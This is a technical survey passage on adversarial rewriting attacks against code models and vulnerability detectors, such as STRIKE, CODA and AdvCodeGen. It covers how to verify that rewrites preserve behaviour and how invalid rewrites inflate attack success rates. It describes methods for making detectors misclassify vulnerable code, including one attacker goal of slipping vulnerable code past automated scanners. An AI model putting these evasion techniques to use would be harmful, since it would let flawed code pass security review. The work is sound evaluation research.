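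The result also depends on what the tool compares. DIFUZZI compares return values and printed output but not changes to files or global variables. It counts two failing runs as agreement, so it misses a rewrite that replaces one exception with another. It also deliberately avoids inputs that make the original program fail, and only 8 of about 459,000 generated inputs did so. That makes sense for comparing solutions to programming exercises, but in a vulnerability study the inputs that crash the program matter most.

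Dristi and Dwyer evaluated DIFUZZI on 500 pairs of programs, using the benchmarks' own tests to determine which pairs differed. For HumanEval, they used an extended version with a median of 944 tests per problem. DIFUZZI detected every difference that came from a single edit, but only 92% of the differences between independently written solutions. The benchmarks' tests had caught the other 8%, so it is worth running both DIFUZZI and a fixed set of tests.

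### Sanitizers

Comparing outputs is not enough for C, because a program can write outside an array and still print the right answer. A sanitizer makes many such errors visible. AddressSanitizer, for example, surrounds each variable with a forbidden zone and stops the program when it touches one. It can report only what happens in the runs it observes, and it generally misses an overflow that stays within a single object:

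```c
struct user { char name[8]; int admin; };

void set_name(struct user *u, const char *s) {
    strcpy(u->name, s);
}
```

A ten-character name takes up eleven bytes with its terminating zero, so the last three overwrite part of `admin`. AddressSanitizer normally reports nothing, because all eleven bytes are inside the structure.

Sanitizer results can mislead a validity check. One of AdvCodeGen's rules wraps separate variables in a structure. If it moves a buffer and the variable next to it into one structure, a small overflow between them may no longer trigger a report, so the rewrite appears to have removed a bug that is still there.

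### STRIKE's static audit and the Juliet runs

Duan and colleagues combine static checks with execution. They first audit each final program that STRIKE produces, using its syntax tree and a record of the changes. In addition to the check for inserted code described earlier, the audit covers three kinds of change. For loops and branches, it compares conditions, bodies, side effects, loop updates and jumps. For reordering, it checks that the statements are the same and that their new order respects any apparent dependencies between them. For renaming, it checks that the change is consistent within the scope and causes no collision or capture.

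| Kind of rewrite | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted code | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
| Loops and branches | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Reordered statements | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

Rewrites of loops and branches have the lowest pass rate, which fits the number of conditions they have to meet. The pass rates measure agreement with the audit's rules, not equivalence. As shown earlier, an inserted division by zero can satisfy the rule for inserted code, and two statements that read from the same input stream may have no apparent dependency.

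For the vulnerability task, Duan and colleagues also ran the Juliet programs. They ran each original three times and kept it only if the result was the same every time, then ran the rewritten version with the same inputs and time limit. A rewritten vulnerable program had to show the same category of failure as the original, and a rewritten benign program had to produce the same output.

| Model under attack | Eligible programs | Programs with a reliable result | Behaviour preserved |
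|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 1,742 | 1,538 (88.29%) | 98.61% |
| CodeGPT | 1,782 | 1,571 (88.16%) | 98.78% |
| CodeT5 | 1,738 | 1,526 (87.80%) | 98.39% |

The preservation rates imply that 19 to 25 rewritten programs per model changed behaviour. Duan and colleagues' success rates suggest that about nine in ten of these still fooled the model. They count an attack as successful only if it passes the static audit, so the audit probably missed most of the behaviour changes that were later found by running the programs.

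This is the most direct evidence of preserved behaviour for any of the attacks on fine-tuned models described so far, but it depends on the inputs that come with Juliet. Duan and colleagues did not search for other inputs on which the two versions might differ. They acknowledge that leaving out the roughly 12% of programs without a reliable result may bias the figures. For clone detection and summarisation, the static audit is the only direct check on behaviour.

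### Symbolic execution

Testing tries one input at a time. Symbolic execution runs a program with a symbol in place of the input and records the condition under which the program takes each path. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then looks for an input that separates the two versions. For `odd`, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the original with an unknown `n`. It returns 1 if `n % 2 == 1` and 0 otherwise.
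2. Run the rewrite with the same `n`. It returns 1 if the last bit of `n` is 1 and 0 otherwise.
3. List the combinations in which the results differ. There are two: the original returns 1 and the rewrite 0, or the other way round.
4. Ask the solver for a value of `n` in each case. The first case has none. In the second, `n` must have a last bit of 1 and a remainder other than 1, and −1 is a solution.

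If the original condition had been `n % 2 != 0`, the solver would have found no solution in either case. That would have proved the two versions equivalent for all 2³² inputs on machines that use two's complement for negative numbers, as current ones do.

CrossHair, a tool for Python, uses this approach to look for differences between two functions. The proof is complete only if the tool explores every path, the solver solves every query, and the tool models library calls correctly. A function that applies the test from `odd` to each element of a 20-element array and counts the odd ones has 2²⁰ paths, about a million. *Symbolon* (2026) explains that even a single path can take a lot of computation when conditions or memory addresses depend on the input through bit operations or pointer arithmetic. If the tool stops early without finding a difference, the remaining paths are unchecked.

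### Bounded equivalence checking

A bounded model checker translates the whole program into one formula after unrolling its loops a fixed number of times. To compare two C functions, a researcher can write a small harness:

```c
int n = nondet_int();
assert(odd_old(n) == odd_new(n));
```

The call `nondet_int()` stands for any integer. The checker uses a solver to search for a value that makes the assertion fail. For our pair, the solver would again find a negative odd number.

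A bounded checker can miss differences that appear only after more loop iterations than it unrolls. Suppose a rewrite of the counting function also changes its counter from `int` to `unsigned char`. The results first differ at 256 odd elements, when the new counter wraps around to 0, so a checker that unrolls the loop 100 times can't find the difference. The harness also adds assumptions. For example, if it gives every pointer argument a separate array, the check doesn't cover cases where two pointers refer to the same memory.

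Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, use this kind of checking to compare old and new versions of C functions. They distinguish three standards:

- Full equivalence requires both versions to terminate on the same inputs and give the same outputs.
- Partial equivalence requires the same outputs only where the old version terminates.
- Conditional equivalence requires the same outputs only where the old version already had some desired property, such as running without a memory error.

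The tool checks conditional equivalence, which is right for bug fixes but too weak for an attack on a vulnerability detector. Conditional equivalence would allow a rewrite to add the length check to `greet`, because the old version was unsafe for long names. Charalambous and colleagues also limit their guarantee to inputs on which both versions terminate, so it does not cover the `while` loop that runs forever because `continue` skips its increment.

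They ran their checker on the C programs in EqBench, a collection of program pairs labelled equivalent or not, and found nine pairs wrongly labelled equivalent, which shows that a checker can correct human labels. According to *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), EqBench has only 147 equivalent pairs in C and Java together.

### Translation validation with Alive2

Alive2 checks changes made by LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe how it compares two functions in LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), the language that the compiler uses between source code and machine code. To apply it to `odd`, a researcher would compile both versions to IR without optimisation and give them to the tool. Alive2 then works roughly as follows:

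1. It translates each function into formulas for the values it returns, its effects on memory and the inputs that cause undefined behaviour.
2. It asks a solver for an input on which the second function does something that the first doesn't allow.
3. It reports either that the change seems correct or a specific input that shows the failure.

This checks refinement, the one-way standard that compilers use. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr illustrate it with two functions. The first divides `x` by `y`, and the second does the same except that it returns 8888 when `y` is zero. Division by zero is undefined, so the second function may replace the first. The first may not replace the second, because that would make a defined result undefined.

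A study of vulnerable code should run the check in both directions, because a one-way check accepts a transformation that repairs the vulnerability. Even a two-way check treats the two versions as equivalent on any input where both have undefined behaviour, even if one overflows a buffer and the other divides by zero. A sanitizer can distinguish those errors when the program runs.

Work with Alive2 also shows how weak existing tests can be. Lopes and colleagues used Alive2 to check the compiler's changes to the roughly 22,000 files in LLVM's unit test suite and found 47 new bugs, even though LLVM's developers keep all the tests passing. Lopes and Regehr explain that these tests are often coarse. For example, a test of an optimisation that replaces a division with a shift may only check that the output contains a shift.

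The tool unrolls loops only up to a bound and doesn't analyze code across function boundaries. The solver often takes too long on floating-point operations, wide divisions and complicated memory accesses. A result also holds only for the IR that the front end produced, so it depends on choices such as whether plain `char` is signed.

### Proving a rule once

All these methods compare one pair of programs at a time. For a rule that an attack applies thousands of times, researchers could instead prove the rule once, as mentioned earlier. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, write such a rule as a precondition, a pattern and a replacement. For our example, it could be:

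n ≥ 0 ⊨ (n % 2 == 1) ⇒ ((n & 1) != 0)

We can prove the two conditions equivalent by writing n as 2q + r, where r is 0 or 1. Because n is not negative, C's remainder is r, which is also the last binary digit of n. Both conditions are therefore true exactly when r is 1. The proof fails without the precondition, because the remainder of a negative odd number is −1.

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of an argument like this. Writing the proofs used to take a lot of expert work, but language models can now do much of it. Liao and colleagues' tool, Trivet, automatically generates the theorem and the routine parts of the proof. A language model then fills in the rest or proposes a counterexample, and Lean checks the result, so a mistake by the model can't lead to a false verdict.

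Trivet proved all 74 valid LLVM transformations in its evaluation and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. These included rules for integers of any width, which Alive2 can't handle because it needs a fixed number of bits. Of 30 valid transformations with fixed widths and no loops, Alive2 verified 20 and timed out on the other 10. Trivet handles only a restricted class of loops.

A checked proof still assumes that the formal model of the language matches the real compiler and that the theorem describes the rule people actually use. The rewriting tool must also apply the rule correctly. For the rule above, the tool has to establish that `n` isn't negative at each place it would make the change, or leave the code there as it is.

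Attacks on code models have rarely used these methods. Jung and colleagues suggest symbolic execution or formal verification as future work. Uhm and colleagues acknowledge that a set of binary-code rewrites they borrowed from earlier work has not been formally verified. Asgari and colleagues list releasing validators among the field's future needs. Machine-checked rules would be especially useful for datasets of isolated functions, because proving a rule requires no headers, build system or tests. The tool would only need to confirm the rule's preconditions from the function's text.

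## How invalid rewrites change reported attack success

An invalid rewrite affects an attack success rate only if it changes the model's answer. The rate can therefore be badly wrong even when few rewrites are invalid, or nearly right when many are. The size of the error depends on how the attack searches, when the check runs and how the evaluation counts programs that couldn't be checked.

### Raw and confirmed rates

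Suppose a model originally answers correctly on N programs. An attack changes S of these answers, and V of the S rewrites responsible pass a stated validity check. Then

raw ASR = S / N and confirmed ASR = V / N.

Write q for the invalid share of the successes, (S − V) / S. The inflation is the gap between the two rates:

raw ASR − confirmed ASR = raw ASR × q.

If an attack changes 80 answers out of 100 and 20 of those 80 rewrites fail the check, q is 25%. The raw ASR is 80%, the confirmed ASR is 60%, and the inflation is 20 points.

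A confirmed ASR can still be inflated if the check misses invalid rewrites. The test suites that Dristi and Dwyer measured missed about a fifth of the wrong programs, so similar suites would probably leave some of the inflation in place.

### How a search collects invalid rewrites

Papers that report a check usually give the share of all rewritten programs that passed it, but the formula needs the share of successful rewrites that passed. These shares can differ greatly because an attack tries many rewrites of the same program and keeps one that changes the model's answer.

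Suppose 5% of candidates are invalid, and that invalid candidates change the answer 60% of the time and valid ones 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are invalid and 30 of those succeed, while 950 are valid and 95 of those succeed. So 30 of the 125 successes are invalid, or 24%. In general, if a share e of candidates is invalid, and invalid and valid candidates succeed at rates a and b,

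q = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·b),

which is larger than e whenever a is larger than b.

Invalid candidates may well succeed more often than valid ones, because changing what a program does may change the correct answer, as it did for `greet` when the added length check removed its overflow. A hypothetical detector never changes its answer on valid rewrites, so the true attack success rate against it is zero, but it does change its answer on 60% of invalid ones. If 5% of candidates are invalid, an attack that gets 20 independent tries per program would have a raw ASR of 46% against this detector, and one that gets 100 tries would have 95%.

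Tian and colleagues use this effect to guide their attack, CODA. In their example, CodeBERT correctly classifies both the program under attack, which sorts an array, and a training program that tests whether a number is a palindrome. They call the palindrome program an "invalid" adversarial example for the sorting program, since CodeBERT classifies it differently only because it does something different. CODA then gives the sorting program the palindrome program's loop style and variable names. The result is still meant to sort, but CodeBERT classifies it as a palindrome test with 90.88% confidence.

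CODA's method is sound if every rule preserves behaviour. But a faulty rule that made the program behave more like the other class would also help change the prediction, and CODA would count the change as a success.

Many searches also build each candidate on an earlier one. STRIKE, the attack by Duan and colleagues, keeps the candidate that most reduces the model's confidence in the right answer and then changes it further. An undetected fault in that candidate usually carries over to every candidate built from it.

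### Checking during or after the search

The timing of the check also affects reported attack success. With the same invented rates, an attack could make up to 20 independent tries per program, stopping when the answer first changes. Each try has a 0.125 probability of changing the answer and a 0.095 probability of changing it with a valid rewrite.

| Procedure | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
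| No check | 1 − 0.875²⁰ | 93% |
| Check only the program that the search returns | 0.76 × (1 − 0.875²⁰) | 71% |
| Check every candidate during the search | 1 − 0.905²⁰ | 86% |

The last row shows what the attack can achieve with valid rewrites. With no check, the reported rate is 7 points too high. With a check at the end, it is 15 points too low, because the search stopped at an invalid success when a later try might have produced a valid one. The numbers will differ in practice because real tries are not independent and some programs are harder to attack than others. The order of the three rates will be the same if the check at the end is the only thing that ends the attempt.

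STRIKE checks syntax and apparent dependencies during the search, but its full static audit and the execution tests come afterwards. The published algorithm returns the first program that changes the model's answer, and Duan and colleagues do not describe resuming the search if the audit rejects that program. Their confirmed ASR may therefore understate what STRIKE could achieve, but only slightly, because the rates are already above 96%.

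The timing makes no difference when an attack has only one try. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, for example, Sun and colleagues give every renamed variable the same name, so the attack has no second renaming to try if the code fails to compile.

### Programs without a verdict

STRIKE directly measures the inflation for vulnerability detection. On the Juliet programs with a reliable result, raw ASR was only 1.1 to 1.5 points higher than confirmed ASR. Every counted success had already passed the static audit, so the gap reflects only the additional faults that execution revealed.

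Both rates also leave out the roughly 12% of programs without a reliable result. For CodeBERT, the 1,742 programs divide approximately as follows:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Answer changed, behaviour preserved | 1,501 |
| Answer changed, behaviour not preserved | 19 |
| Answer not changed, or attack failed the audit | 18 |
| No reliable result from execution | 204 |

The reported confirmed ASR of 97.57% is 1,501 divided by the 1,538 programs in the first three rows. Counting all 204 programs in the last row as failed attacks, and then as successes, shows how much they could change the rate. If c is the share of programs with a verdict and C is the confirmed ASR among them, the rate for all programs lies between c·C and c·C + (1 − c).

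| Model | Raw ASR | Confirmed ASR | Unchecked programs counted as failures | Unchecked programs counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 98.82% | 97.57% | 86.1% | 97.9% |
| CodeGPT | 98.71% | 97.62% | 86.1% | 97.9% |
| CodeT5 | 97.83% | 96.35% | 84.6% | 96.8% |

The true figure is probably closer to the upper end, since there is no reason to think that all 204 programs were broken. But the reason for each exclusion matters. If the original program gives a different result each time it runs, its exclusion is not evidence against the rewrite. If the original builds and the rewritten version does not, the rewrite is invalid, and excluding the program hides a failed attack. Duan and colleagues do not report how many exclusions were of each kind. If the rewrite had broken the build for 41 of the 204, counting those as failures and still excluding the rest would reduce the rate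 from 97.57% to 95.0%.

Sun and colleagues handle such cases better by keeping programs that no longer compile in the denominator and counting them as failed attacks. The 131 renamed functions that GCC rejected therefore lower the ASR. But outside the CodeAstra subset that GCC checked, nobody knows which renamings to count as failures.

The gap could matter when success rates are low. With a string optimised on another model, renaming changed 4.72% of CodeAstra's correct answers, or about 163 out of 3,454. If 9.1% of all renamings failed to compile, as in the checked subset, that would be about 314 functions. Without a compile result for each function, a pass rate of 90.9% doesn't rule out that most of the 163 successes were broken code. In general, if a share u of the final programs is invalid, the confirmed ASR can be as low as the raw ASR minus u, or zero if u is larger.

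### What a control can show

Comparing two versions of an attack can sometimes limit how much of the reported success could be due to invalid rewrites, even without further checking. When Sun and colleagues optimised the new variable name on CodeAstra itself, the success rate of renaming rose from 4.72% to 85.41%. The compile failures probably come from the text that the attack replaces. If so, both versions would break much the same functions, and broken code alone couldn't explain most of the increase.

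Separate success rates for each kind of rewrite also help show how much invalid rewrites could inflate the combined rate. At least one of the five rewrites fooled GPT-5-mini on 44.04% of the vulnerable functions it had originally detected. Renaming, the least reliable of the five, succeeded on 10.62%. Even if every successful renaming were invalid and no other rewrite worked on those functions, the combined rate would still be 33.4%.

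Another control in the same study is less informative. Sun and colleagues applied their attacks to 500 benign functions, and each model still answered "benign" for every function it had called benign before the attack. They take this as evidence that the attacks do not corrupt labels. But the strings were optimised to make a model answer "benign", so that answer would probably survive even if the rewrite had damaged the function.

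### Why tests on other programs do not give a correction

Jung and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 51.18% for AdvCodeGen across six models and two datasets. They give one of the twelve results being averaged, for CodeBERT on Devign, as 29.15% in one comparison and 18.88% in another, and only the lower figure produces the stated average.

Of the 160 HumanEval-X programs that Jung and colleagues tested, 149 passed after four steps. Multiplying the 51.18% ASR by 149/160 would give a confirmed ASR of 47.7%, but this assumes that invalid rewrites are as common in BigVul and Devign as in short programming exercises, and that they fool a detector no more often than valid ones.

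Even if the first assumption were right, the second would matter a great deal. Jung and colleagues did not select the 160 tested programs for having fooled a detector. In the attack, AdvCodeGen tries another rule or prompt whenever the detector still gives the right answer, up to a retry limit. The table takes the 6.9% failure rate from the tests as the invalid share of candidates and varies how often invalid candidates succeed:

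| Success rate of invalid candidates relative to valid ones | Invalid share of successes | Implied confirmed ASR |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 6.9% | 47.7% |
| 3 times as high | 18.1% | 41.9% |
| 10 times as high | 42.5% | 29.4% |

These rows are not estimates, because the tests measure neither the ratio nor the failure rate on vulnerable functions. The ratio could be high here because Jung and colleagues count only vulnerable functions that the model classifies as benign after the rewrite. A rewrite that accidentally fixes the vulnerability would produce the same change in classification, and the new classification would be correct.

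Against CodeBERT, STRIKE changed 99.23% of correct "vulnerable" answers to "benign" and 98.50% of correct "benign" answers to "vulnerable". Invalid rewrites can inflate these two rates by different amounts, since the new "benign" answer is correct if the rewrite removed the flaw, and the new "vulnerable" answer is correct if the rewrite added one. Duan and colleagues do not report the confirmed ASR separately for the two directions.

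### Comparisons between attacks

Researchers usually present a new attack by showing that it has a higher ASR than older ones. If the attacks follow different rules about what counts as valid, the more permissive one has an advantage. Suppose the invented attack with a raw ASR of 93% is compared with a stricter attack that produces no invalid rewrites and succeeds on 12% of its tries instead of 10%. The stricter attack reaches 92% after 20 tries, so it loses by about a point, even though the permissive attack reaches only 86% when limited to valid rewrites.

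Something similar happened with attacks on models of ordinary English text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler had reported the higher success rate, but it also accepted looser synonyms. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a five-point scale where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's averaged 2.70.

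Some changes clearly altered the correct label. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's prediction changed from positive to negative, and many readers would also judge the new version negative.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but required much closer synonyms, more similar sentences and no new grammatical errors. They chose the similarity thresholds so that people would, on average, agree that the meaning was unchanged. The attack applied these constraints at every step, which avoids the problem with late checks. Its success rate against BERT models on five datasets fell from between 85.0% and 95.1% to between 5.3% and 14.8%, a drop of 71 to 88 points.

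They also ran both search methods under the same constraints on a dataset of film reviews:

| Constraints | TextFooler's search | GeneticAttack's search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's original ones | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Stricter ones | 10.6% | 12.0% |

GeneticAttack's search was better in both rows, although it needed more than 40 times as many queries to the model. TextFooler's reported lead came from its looser constraints.

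The limit on how far a replacement word could differ in meaning accounted for most of the drop in attack success. On IMDB film reviews, the strict attack succeeded 13.9% of the time. Removing only this limit raised the rate to 87.1%, while removing only the grammar check raised it to 15.0%. A paper can thus list several checks and still report a misleading success rate because the most important one is too weak.

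The size of the drop should not be carried over to code, because similarity of meaning is a matter of degree, while a code rewrite either preserves the chosen observable behaviour or does not. A strict similarity threshold also rejects many acceptable paraphrases, so some of the lost successes were valid. The reversal is more relevant to code because it depends only on two attacks having different standards.

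Comparisons of code attacks can have the same problem. Du and colleagues compared five attacks on three models and three tasks. MHM, which picks new names at random, had the highest average ASR, at 57.83%, while ALERT averaged 20.32%. To assess the quality of the attacked code, they measured the shares of identifiers and tokens that changed, the edit distance, and the CodeBERT similarity between the original and attacked code. These measures would not distinguish a harmless new name from one that captures another variable. Du and colleagues suggest that MHM's unnatural names work because they are unlike the models' training code. That is plausible, but the figures do not show whether invalid renamings also contributed.

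Rules that risk changing a program's behavior do not always produce a high ASR. Another attack in the same study, StyleTransfer, adds log statements and `try` blocks, reorders statements and conditions, and converts loops and `switch` statements. Its ASR averaged 12.12%, and was less than 1% on clone detection, even with up to 500 candidates per program. Adding a log message to one of two similar functions usually leaves them doing a similar job, so a clone detector's answer should rarely change.

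The comparison between STRIKE and CODA on Juliet is more reliable. STRIKE's average ASR was 98.54% and CODA's was 93.32%, and Duan and colleagues describe the strategy-specific audit and execution tests only for STRIKE. On the programs with a verdict, STRIKE's average confirmed ASR is 97.2%, still higher than CODA's unconfirmed rate, so STRIKE leads despite being held to a stricter standard. The excluded programs remain a weakness because there is no confirmed rate for CODA to compare with the lower bounds.

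### Training on the attacked programs

Researchers often reuse successful attacks as training data to make a model more robust. They give each rewritten program the original label, which is wrong if the rewrite has changed the correct answer. For example, if a rewrite repairs a vulnerable function but the label stays "vulnerable", a detector trained on it learns to ignore the repair.

Duan and colleagues split each test set into two parts and attacked the first. For each input, they added the successful variant to the training data or, if there was none, the variant that most reduced the attack score. They then attacked the second part and kept the successful variants as a fixed test. Invalid rewrites can therefore train the model on wrong answers and cause the test to count wrong answers as correct.

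Invalid rewrites probably have little effect on STRIKE's reported attack success. After training on STRIKE's programs, the three vulnerability detectors correctly classified an average of 68.62% of the STRIKE test variants, without becoming less accurate on unmodified code. Fewer than 2% of the final programs behaved differently when executed, so a few wrong labels cannot explain most of that result.

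AdvCodeGen's training results are harder to interpret. Jung and colleagues collected 432 successful attacks on CodeBERT, used 90% of them for training and validation, and kept the rest for testing. CodeBERT's accuracy on attacked programs rose from 37.21% to 97.73%. However, all these programs started as vulnerable functions, and a separate classifier could distinguish the rewritten code from ordinary code with at least 81.61% accuracy. CodeBERT may therefore have learned to classify code as vulnerable when it has traces of GPT-4o-mini's rewriting. If so, it would do the same when a rewrite had removed the vulnerability, and a test that used the original label would count this as correct. Adding rewritten benign functions to both the training and test data would reveal such a shortcut.

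In the text study, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 film reviews, and the strict version produced only 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the original training data and trained BERT with five random seeds. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the strict examples slightly raised it. Neither set significantly changed robustness. Because the sets differed greatly in size, the experiment does not isolate the effect of wrong labels, but it gives no reason to expect a few wrong labels to have a large effect.

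### When an invalid rewrite still exposes a fault

A rewrite can change a program's behaviour and still reveal a mistake by the model. Suppose a function copies its input into a buffer that is too small, and a rewrite accidentally changes the return value. The overflow is still there, so a detector that now answers "safe" is wrong. Counting only rewrites that preserve behaviour would omit this mistake. Jha and Reddy defend CodeAttack on similar grounds, arguing that a person would still understand the altered code.

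The objection is correct, but someone then has to check the label instead of the behaviour. For vulnerable code, one can do this by replaying the input that triggers the flaw, as Zhu and colleagues did. Duan and colleagues' rule for vulnerable programs is similar, so their confirmed ASR can include programs whose other behaviour has changed. When a function can't run, unchanged behaviour is often the only reason to believe that the old label still applies. If the rewrite may have changed the behaviour, a reviewer has to determine the label from the code.

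The purpose of the attack also matters. Code that no longer compiles can still be a fair test of summarisation. But Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to get vulnerable code past an automatic scanner and into a working product, and code that doesn't compile is useless for that. Morris and colleagues also accept that different uses call for different constraints. A study can report separate success rates for label-preserving changes and valid rewrites, as long as it does not compare them as if they measured the same thing.

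### What a paper has to report

An ASR can be interpreted if the paper gives the following information:

1. **The standard and the check.** The paper should define observable behaviour and describe the check in enough detail to repeat it, including compiler options, added headers and test inputs.
2. **The counts behind the rate.** For each model, readers need the number of programs attacked, answers changed, changed answers that passed the check, changed answers that failed, and changed answers without a verdict. The same counts for each rule and each direction of change show where the successes come from. AdvCodeGen's rule for removing `goto`, for example, has an ASR of 33.33% against GraphCodeBERT, which could come from as few as three functions.
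3. **The reason for each missing verdict.** Originals that fail to build or run should be separate from rewrites that break a working program. The second group belongs in the denominator as failed attacks. For the first group, the paper can give bounds.
4. **The search budget and the timing of the check.** The paper should state how many candidates the attack may try, whether the check covers each one, and whether the search continues after a rejection.
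5. **The same treatment for every attack in a comparison.** This includes the older attacks, even if their original papers used a weaker check.

When researchers cannot run the programs in a study, they can estimate the inflation by checking a random sample of successes. If independent reviewers find 8 invalid rewrites among 100 successes, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 4% to 15%. A raw ASR of 60% would then correspond to a confirmed ASR between 51% and 58%. The 100 files that Rath and colleagues inspected cannot be used to estimate q, because they came from all of NatGVD's output rather than only its successes. Publishing each successful rewrite with its original would let other researchers draw a random sample of successes or apply a stricter check later.
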